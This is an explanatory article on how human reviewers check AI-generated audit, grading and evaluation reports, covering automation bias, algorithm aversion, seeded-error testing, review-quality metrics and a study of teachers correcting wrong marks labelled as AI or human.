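# How Human Reviewers Check AI-Generated Audit and Evaluation Reports

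## What it means to review a report written by an AI

Human review of an AI-generated report means that a person checks it before accepting, signing or acting on it. In 2026, for example, the accounting firm KPMG used more than 100 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work with little direction) to audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized firms listed in London. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), the agents gathered, analysed and documented the data, then drafted conclusions. Staff checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions. An audit partner then had to sign off.

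That signature had no consequences for the company, because KPMG ran the experiment alongside a conventional audit and relied on the conventional one. But the partner's position will soon be common. In November KPMG (2026) announced a system in which agents write the first-pass documentation while auditors direct and review it, and its US firm aims to use the system in all its private-company audits in 2027. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports an August 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner, which found that 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way, with drafting audit reports among the main uses.

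The KPMG trial also helps show why the job is hard. The firm's head of audit said the AI went into more depth than the regular team in several cases. In one area, though, an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to step in. Whoever signs such a file has to find the bad passage among many good ones.

The reports covered here are audit findings, assurance reports (in which an outside firm tells a client whether a system or programme works as it should), marks on students' work, peer reviews of scientific papers, and verdicts on whether another AI system is safe or fair. Readers rely on the judgement in these reports instead of examining the thing itself. A parent does not re-mark the essay and a minister does not re-test the computer system, so an error that the reviewer misses tends to spread widely.

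### Four tasks called "review"

Organisations use the one word for tasks that ask quite different things of a person.

Correcting a draft means finding its mistakes and fixing them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient. According to the framework, success at catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether this reviewer can detect them, and whether the available remedies work. Some errors can't be detected from the report alone. For example, a reviewer needs the ledger to spot an invented figure in a plausible table.

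Approving a draft means giving permission for it to go out. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a mandatory sign-off a "gate", because nothing leaves the process until the person acts. It calls the person a "switch" when the document would go out anyway and they can only stop or change it. Neither term implies that the person has read the document. A partner can open a gate by signing a report unread, which is why *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a gate passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". With a switch, a reviewer who read everything and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never opened the document.

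A reviewer may also have to weigh the report's conclusion against other evidence. Every sentence in a draft can be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, because the client's own estimate or a site visit contradicts it. Baum and Laux distinguish between a person who forms a judgement independently of the system and one who forms it through the system. Someone who reads the AI's finding first, and then looks only at the evidence it cites, is close to judging through the system. Agreement between that person and the AI is weaker evidence for the finding than agreement between two people who worked separately.

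Reviewing a report can also mean deciding whether to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) which found that people who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between AI and human content, while people who had to decide whether to follow it preferred human advice. That preference was weaker when the matter had little to do with them personally. The participants were consumers, not auditors, so the finding may not apply to auditors. It is still a good reason not to treat favourable ratings of AI text as evidence that people will rely on it for their own decisions.

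In any of these tasks the reviewer can also escalate, which means passing the document on for further review instead of settling it.

### Why the safeguard is usually a person

Institutions rely on human oversight partly because technical safeguards don't remove all risk. Gaube and colleagues call it "a critical—and perhaps final—safeguard", and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

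Reviewing an AI-written report is also a matter of accountability. The Irish Times reports that Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, considers that the auditor remains accountable whatever technology the firm uses. An AI system cannot lose a licence or answer to a tribunal, so a named person must be responsible for the report.

Human review is also easy to promise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that companies selling AI chatbots disclose that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check important information. This shifts much of the checking to users. Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement, when badly designed, creates an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

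All of this assumes that a person who receives an AI's report will check it. Scrutiny here means that checking, as seen in the errors reviewers catch, the changes they make, the questions they raise or the time they spend. Psychologists have two well-known but conflicting ideas about what happens to scrutiny when the author is a machine.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The idea came out of aviation research in the 1990s, when Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues asked whether cockpit aids designed to reduce human error were also creating new kinds of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes commission errors, where people follow a wrong instruction from the aid, from omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

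In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid gave no alert for six events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84% correct responses to about 89%.

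A reviewer makes a commission error by signing off on a false finding when the file contains evidence that refutes it, and an omission error by failing to notice what the draft left out. Omission errors are probably harder to avoid, because the missing material isn't on the page to check.

Telling people to be careful did not help much. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found no effect from instructing students that they must verify the aid's directives, adding the word "Verify" to each directive, or seating a second crew member beside them. Teaching them about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors, to 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but it did not change omission errors. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent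 it. Both findings can hold if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's advice less weight than identical advice from a person. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in which simple statistical rules had outperformed human judges, but the experts concerned did not believe the results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this resistance its current name and proposed a cause.

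In five studies, participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. The model forecast better in every study. Participants who had seen it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was broadly true even of those who had seen it beat the human. People seem to judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's.

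An AI label on a report could make a reviewer either less or more careful. A reviewer with automation bias relies on the draft, checks less of the underlying evidence, and misses errors they would have noticed in a colleague's work. A reviewer with algorithm aversion expects mistakes and looks for them, or at least questions passages they would have accepted from a colleague. The experiments described in later sections conflict: some reviewers defer to a report labeled as AI-written, some discount it, and some treat it like a report from any other source.

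Part of the trouble is that algorithm aversion is a narrower finding than its fame suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model err chose it more often than they chose the human. Their own experiments held the advice constant and changed only the source label, the statement of whether it came from an algorithm or from people. They measured the result as weight on advice:

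weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far people move from their first guess toward the advice they receive, with 0 meaning they ignore it and 1 meaning they adopt it. Someone who first guesses 143, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153 has a weight of 0.5. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and all of them saw the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Weight on advice averaged 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a human. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues later tried to produce aversion by showing participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect, but found appreciation in both of their studies.

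People can still be averse to algorithmic advice, particularly those who do most reviewing. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments and finds a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that depends strongly on context. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which tries to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 results by considering how capable people think the AI is and how much the task calls for personal treatment. Because aversion varies so much with context, the small average is not much use for predicting how a given reviewer will treat a given report.

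Professionals can give too little weight to a machine's advice even when they have no human adviser to listen to instead. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but the study found no average improvement in their diagnoses. The latest version of the paper estimates that they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, where an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1.

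### Trusting AI and finding its errors

Much of the research above is about whether people trust AI. An organisation that relies on human review needs to know whether its reviewers find the errors in the reports they check. Findings about trust do not necessarily show this, though it is easy to assume they do.

The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Although they underrated the aid, they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Anyone who measured their trust with a questionnaire would have wrongly expected them to check the aid carefully.

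In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, yet seeing its predictions moved their own 18.3% closer to the AI's. This shift helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain, so the gains and losses cancelled out. How much a radiologist trusts the AI on average therefore matters less to the patient than whether the radiologist departs from it in the right cases. The radiologists also behaved as though the AI's reading were independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. A reviewer who has read the same file as the AI can make the same mistake by treating their agreement as independent confirmation. The comparison is limited because this AI was a 2019 image classifier that produced probabilities, not prose.

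Trust has some bearing on how thoroughly people check AI drafts. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI for clinical documentation, found that they reported verifying about 70% of the drafted content on average. Those with higher trust verified less completely, and those who had seen the tools make errors verified more. These findings are self-reported, though. For the other 30%, the survey can't distinguish clinicians who may have skimmed passages they had good reason to think safe from those who may have stopped paying attention.

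Weight on advice also cannot measure how well someone reviews a report, because it describes a response to a single number, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. A reviewer can accept the report's conclusion but strike out a paragraph, or distrust the whole report but miss a false figure in it. A reviewer who objects to every passage will catch every error, but the author will learn no more about where the errors are than from a reviewer who accepts everything. To study scrutiny properly, researchers need a document whose errors they already know, so that they can count how many the reviewer catches and how many sound passages the reviewer wrongly objects to.

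## How the quality of a review can be measured

A firm can't judge how closely its reviewers check reports from the number of corrections alone, because that number also depends on how many errors the reports contained. Suppose reviewers make 4 corrections to a typical AI-written report and 8 to a typical human-written one. If the AI report had 5 errors and the human report had 16, the reviewers caught 80% of the errors in the AI report and 50% of those in the human one. If the AI report had 16 errors and the human report had 10, they caught 25% and 80%.

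Researchers can measure the quality of a review by planting errors in the document, known as seeded errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI models, not people, as reviewers of scientific manuscripts, but the same kinds of errors could be used to test human reviewers. In one example, the abstract reports a 2.5-fold speed-up, while the results report 2.25. In another, a p-value of 0.08 is added to a claim that a method "significantly outperforms" the baseline, although that value is too high to count as significant by the usual standard. Other errors describe comparable performance as superior, or reverse a statement about how the researchers divided their data.

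A careful reader can catch most of these errors from the manuscript alone, because they contradict something else in it. This makes the test fair but narrow, since it doesn't cover omissions or errors that only outside evidence would expose.

### Three study designs

Seeded errors let researchers count how many errors a reviewer catches and misses, but researchers still have to decide what to compare. A reviewer may treat an AI report differently because of its source label or its text, and common study designs handle these two causes in different ways.

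The cleanest way to study how an AI or human label affects a review is to give every reviewer the same text and vary only who they are told wrote it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this with managers who reviewed documents containing built-in errors. If researchers assign the labels at random, any systematic difference in the errors caught must come from the label. However, the text has to be believable under either label. AI drafts may contain different kinds of mistakes from human drafts, or smoother prose that makes mistakes harder to spot, and this design can't show how reviewers would cope with those differences. Some reviewers may also ignore the label, so a finding of no effect is ambiguous unless researchers ask afterwards who the reviewers thought had written the document.

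To study the effect of the text itself, researchers can give reviewers real AI and human drafts and hide the source. Supervisors who approve police reports without knowing which officers used AI are in roughly this position. Differences in what reviewers catch then reflect the number and kind of errors and how easy they are to see. However, reviewers may still guess the source from the style, and then their beliefs about AI affect the result.

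In a real workplace, reviewers usually know whether a text was written by AI or a person, and the texts themselves also differ, so a workplace study measures the effects of the label and the text together. An employer deciding whether to introduce AI drafting may want this combined figure, but it is hard to interpret. If an AI label makes reviewers less careful but the AI's errors are easier to see, the two effects could cancel out, and the study would find no difference. Staff may also use AI mainly for routine cases, where drafts would contain fewer errors whoever wrote them. Randomly assigning cases to AI or human drafting would solve that problem but would not separate the effect of the label from that of the text. To separate them, researchers would need to show reviewers both AI and human texts under both labels, including the false ones.

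### Recall, precision and F1

Once the errors are known, recall is the share of them that the reviewer catches, and precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that point to real errors. Take a report with 10 seeded errors. The reviewer raises 8 objections, and 5 of them are right:

recall = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50

precision = 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625

The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

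F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.625 ÷ 1.125 ≈ 0.56

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, which stops reviewers from earning a good score by objecting to everything. If 10 of a report's 100 passages have real problems and the reviewer objects to all 100, recall is 1 and precision is 0.10. An ordinary average would give this reviewer 0.55, about the same as the reviewer in the example, while F1 gives 0.18.

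Wiles and colleagues used F1 as their main measure of review quality, and managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's drafts averaged 0.48. This score is meaningful only when compared with other scores on the same documents, because precision depends on how many errors there are to find. The same person would score higher on a report full of mistakes than on a nearly clean one. F1 also gives recall and precision equal weight. In an audit, a missed misstatement may cost investors a lot of money, while a mistaken objection may take up ten minutes of a colleague's time, so reporting recall and precision separately is useful.

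Precision is also hard to measure because the document may contain real errors that nobody planted, and a reviewer who finds one will appear to have raised a false objection. Someone therefore has to judge every objection that doesn't match the answer key. Ten planted errors are also too few to estimate one reviewer's catch rate reliably. A reviewer who catches 5 of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

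### Ability and willingness to object

A reviewer can miss errors because they don't notice them, or because they have doubts and decide not to raise them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks in which people must pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it in two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted.

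The theory needs two rates. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of errors the reviewer objects to. The false alarm rate is the share of sound passages the reviewer objects to. Each passage arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when that suspicion passes a personal threshold. Erroneous passages arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound passages arouse more than some erroneous ones.

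Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that sound and erroneous passages arouse. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling errors from sound passages. A higher c means the reviewer must be more suspicious before objecting.

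| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Reviewers A and B are almost equally able to tell errors from sound passages, but A has much higher recall because B is less willing to object. Training B to recognise errors would probably be a poor use of money. It might help more to make it easier for B to object, for example by letting B mark a passage as doubtful without having to prove that it is wrong.

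The same calculation applies to experiments on source labels. Suppose recall falls from 0.60 to 0.40 when a draft carries an AI label. If the false alarm rate also falls, from 0.10 to 0.04, reviewers still distinguish errors about as well as before but are more reluctant to object. If the false alarm rate stays at 0.10, d′ falls from 1.53 to 1.03, and reviewers are worse at finding errors. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a study reports only recall.

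Signal detection theory fits some reports better than others. To calculate a false alarm rate, researchers have to count the correct passages, and it isn't obvious whether to count sentences, figures or whole findings. This choice matters less when they compare reviewers on the same document, divided in the same way. The formulas also assume that reviewers' suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and erroneous passages.

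### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Most organisations don't have a complete list of the errors in the reports they review. They can still roughly estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed by having them review the same report separately. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch.

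Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The reviewer with 10 errors found 6 of the other's 12, or half. If that person also found half of all the errors in the report, there must be about 20:

estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. The formula can be biased with numbers this small. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives (13 × 11) ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4 errors in total.

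*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated two-person inspections of computer code under 48 sets of conditions. It found that Chapman's version of the capture-recapture method was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection, and better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. The paper cites a literature review which found that software inspections catch only 57% of defects on average, so another inspection is often worthwhile.

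The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports this underestimation in software development and proposes a correction based on past experience.

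Shared blind spots are more serious, because they can't be detected from the two lists. Suppose the report contains 10 more errors that only the client's ledger would expose, and neither reviewer has the ledger. They still find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, so the formula gives 20, but the true number is 30. This could easily happen with an AI-written report if both reviewers rely on the evidence the AI cited. The estimate can also be far too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the figures and the other on the wording, they may have only 2 errors in common, and the formula would then give 60.

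Many organisations already require a second reviewer, but often in a way that rules out capture-recapture. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, distinguishes between sequential review, in which a second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision, and parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided. Capture-recapture needs parallel review because in sequential review the second person has seen the first person's objections, so the overlap between their objections is weak evidence of how hard the errors are to find.

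Using an AI as one of the reviewers would be inexpensive, and an AI may notice things that people don't. But several AI reviewers add less than the same number of independent reviewers would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

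### What a spot check can rule out

An organisation may instead thoroughly check a few items chosen at random. If it finds no errors, the sample size limits how confidently it can conclude that the work is accurate.

If 10% of items were wrong, the chance that 30 random items would all be right is 0.90 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4%. That is unlikely but not very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out only those error rates that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 30 clean items rule out error rates above 9.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication:

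highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of items checked

If reviewers check 30 items and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10% at 95% confidence. This limit is estimated by dividing 3 by the number of items checked. To rule out an error rate above 1%, an organisation would have to check about 300 items and find no errors.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI. The agents search for papers, screen the abstracts, read the papers that pass, and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version drew on 420 papers. After finalising the system, the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of the screening, full review and extraction steps. They call this a sanity check and do not give an error count.

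Even if the checkers had found no errors in the 30 papers at the extraction step, almost 10% of all the papers, or about 40 of the 420, could still have contained errors. This limit assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they noticed a faulty paper only 57% of the time, the typical rate for software inspections, the limit would rise to about 17%, or 70 papers.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had an AI model from a different company audit random samples of 30 papers. It found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-review decisions, and all the disagreements over full review occurred because it could not open the paper. The researchers caution that agreement between agents does not establish accuracy, because models from different companies may make similar errors.

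*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that a second AI model agreed with all 40 judgements it re-examined in the study's own audit. The study treats this as agreement between two models, not as verification, and adds that 40 out of 40 is still consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 7%.

These limits apply only to random samples. EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but the results must be reweighted before they can be used to draw conclusions about the whole. EDPS also notes that such checks often come after the decision has taken effect and do not help people whose cases are left out of the sample. Many spot checks can also miss an error that occurs in only one type of report.

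AutoAnalysis's findings about people working with AI suggest that a firm should score a draft both before and after review. Across 1,955 comparisons, people working with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by about a third of a standard deviation. The experiments covered many kinds of task, so the figures don't apply directly to report review. Still, a firm that compares AI drafting plus human review with its old, fully human process could see an improvement even if its reviewers were introducing more errors than they removed.

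### Measures that are easier to collect

Organisations tend to rely on what their software already records, such as approvals, edits and time spent. These measures can reveal an obviously careless review, but they don't show how good a review was if it appears careful.

The rate of agreement with the AI is probably the most misleading measure of review quality. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This would be ideal if the system were right in 95% of cases and the officers rejected only the wrong recommendations. If it were right in only 80%, the officers must have followed a wrong recommendation in at least 15% of cases. To tell which is closer to the truth, an auditor would have to measure agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations,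 and approval rates have the same weakness.

The edit rate at least records something the reviewer did. But many edits concern style, and a reviewer can improve every sentence of a paragraph without noticing that its central figure is false. A lack of edits also doesn't show whether an auditor read an AI-drafted finding before submitting it. Edits are more informative when reviewers record why they made them. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log each case in which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. Someone can later check whether those overrides were right, which gives an estimate of precision. The log can't be used to estimate recall, because it doesn't include the errors that reviewers missed.

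Review time is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be thorough. Two minutes, for example, is not enough to review a 40-page report properly. A longer review may mean that the reviewer checked carefully, found the material unfamiliar or was interrupted. Review times are also hard to compare between tasks. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence.

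Reviewers face no penalty for inaccurate self-reports, including stated confidence, and this affects their answers. When Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they wanted additional review of the documents, 98% of one group said yes. In another version, managers earned money for escalating if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost money for escalating if they had caught most of them. Only 45% escalated. The paid version is a much better measure because it tests whether reviewers know how well they have done. Stated confidence could be useful in the same way if researchers compared it with the share of errors each reviewer caught.

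### Seeded errors as a standing practice

These problems are all reasons for the organisation to test reviewers regularly with planted errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether oversight meets the law. An inspector can go through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much, or someone can test whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs. The checklist is much cheaper, but it may only confirm that training took place. In Skitka's experiments, instructions to verify the aid had no effect, which is a reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

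Some organisations can already test their reviewers with deliberate errors. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to find out whether its reviewers' input is meaningful, and some software for drafting police reports can insert errors for the officer to find. Airport security is the established model, and the EDPS recommends it as an example for people who oversee automated decisions.

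Airport screeners look at X-ray images of baggage all day and almost never see a bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Threat image projection deals with this by adding pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of real passengers' bags. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. When the US aviation authority introduced the technology in 2000, the system kept each screener's responses so that officials could judge the performance of security teams, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

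*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the projection system works now. It typically adds the image of a false threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the system removes it and the screener examines the bag again; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Screeners in the EU whose hit rate falls below a set level must take further training.

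Buser and colleagues studied how many projected threats a screener must be shown to measure that person's performance reliably. They analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 projections depending on the period.

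Those numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes to grade individual reviewers of reports. Reliability changes with the length of a test according to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is:

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a test with 100 seeded errors has a reliability of 0.7, one with 10 has a reliability of 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.19. Most of the difference between two reviewers' scores would then be due to luck. The exact figure may not carry over from finding guns in bags to finding errors in reports, but an audit partner who signs a few reports a month will never see hundreds of seeded errors. Seeded testing is therefore more promising for evaluating a department, a checklist or a type of report, where results from many reviewers can be pooled.

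Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport had people try to carry real prohibited items through security. An increase of one standard deviation in the projection score raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a reviewer who finds 90% of planted errors may find a smaller share of real ones.

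Part of the gap may arise because the projections don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible flaws or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. If screeners learn to look for the flaws, their scores rise but they get no better at finding real weapons.

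Familiarity with the test images can have the same effect. The average hit rate at the airport studied by Buser and colleagues rose over four years, but they could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. They also lacked usable data on false alarms, so they couldn't calculate d′, and some of the improvement could have come from screeners becoming more willing to report a threat.

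A planted error in a written report may stand out because its style differs from the surrounding text or because it is a mistake that a person would make and an AI would not. Planting real errors taken from past AI drafts would help with both problems. An organisation can only plant errors where there is an agreed right answer. It can falsify a date or a total, but it is harder to falsify a judgement that a risk is acceptable. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that some legal requirements, such as fairness, have no clear right answer to test against.

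A planted error could also reach the client. Airport software automatically removes the false threat it projects, and a firm that plants errors in its reports would need an equally dependable way to restore the original text before anyone relies on it. Even then, reviewers could start treating every suspicious passage as a test. Buser and colleagues describe this risk at airports, where a screener who learns that an object is not a projection may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests alongside the projections, so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

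## Teachers correcting wrong marks labelled as AI or human

A wrong mark on a student's work is an unusually simple seeded error because the reviewer only has to replace one number with another. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a wrong mark, telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who were told it came from an AI corrected it less. When it was too high, the label made no significant difference.

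### The experiment

In an online survey, each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The student's answer had five parts, and a list showed which were right and wrong. The exercise came with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers saw an answer with four parts right, which deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh. The rest saw an answer with one part right, which deserved 2, so the 5 was lenient. The survey software randomly chose which answer each teacher saw and whether the 5 was labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

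Goulas and colleagues call their outcome the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who raises the harsh 5 to 7 has a gap of |7 − 8| = 1, while a teacher who leaves it at 5 has a gap of 3. A teacher who raises it to 9 also has a gap of 1, because the measure ignores direction. This could hide overcorrection, but the results held when the researchers kept the plus or minus sign and when they dropped marks that went past the fair one. They also held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point, in case teachers disagreed about what the work deserved.

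### Harsh and lenient marks

| | Mean gap, human label | Mean gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The paper's headline figure is that the AI label made the gap 22% larger for harsh marks (0.300 divided by 1.384). The unadjusted difference between the two averages is only 0.200, or about 14%. Comparing teachers of the same subject in the same county raises it to 0.264, and also adjusting for age, gender, education, experience and how generously each teacher had marked a practice exercise raises it to 0.300.

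Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average, but with only about 340 teachers in each, one group can get more of the strict markers by chance. Adjustment corrects for the differences the researchers measured, and is standard practice. Here it increased the estimate by half, so 22% is better read as the higher of two reasonable estimates. The two estimates differ by less than the statistical uncertainty. The interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 8% to about 36% of the gap under the human label.

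Teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. Their average gap of 1.384 marks is 46% of the original three-mark error. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the full 8, 46% would have kept the 5 under the human label and 53% under the AI label, though the real marks were surely more varied. A school that replaced its AI marker with a colleague who made the same mistakes would still have most of the uncorrected error.

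The experiment can't show why teachers corrected so little, because every teacher saw a wrong 5 and nobody marked the exercise without a suggestion. Goulas and colleagues think teachers anchored on the 5, meaning they stayed close to the first number they saw. Some may have hesitated to overrule a colleague or wanted to spare a weak student a 2. Some may also have hurried, since the median teacher finished the 21-question survey in just over seven minutes.

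Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The interval for the label's effect runs from −0.627 to 0.412, which includes 0.300, the effect found for harsh marks. The AI label could therefore have made teachers correct lenient marks less, or a good deal more, without this experiment detecting it.

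Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differs significantly between harsh and lenient marks in a model that combines all the teachers. This is better evidence that direction matters than the separate estimates, which differ by about 0.41, only about one and a half standard errors if the two are independent. The finding that teachers under-correct harsh AI marks is better supported than the finding that they treat lenient ones differently.

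The study's registered plan is another reason for some caution. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, proposed to compare 300 teachers who saw a human first marker with 300 who saw an AI one, and to measure how close their marks came to the first marker's. The public entry does not separate harsh errors from lenient ones. Averaged over both, the AI label kept teachers only about 0.1 of a mark closer to the 5. Still, the harsh result doesn't look like a chance finding from two tests, because a difference that large would turn up about 3 times in 1,000 if the label had no effect.

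### Whether teachers thought the AI was more able

After giving their mark, teachers rated the first marker from −5 to +5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent and comprehension of the reasoning behind the mark. Goulas and colleagues treated these ratings as mediators, or beliefs through which the label might have changed behaviour.

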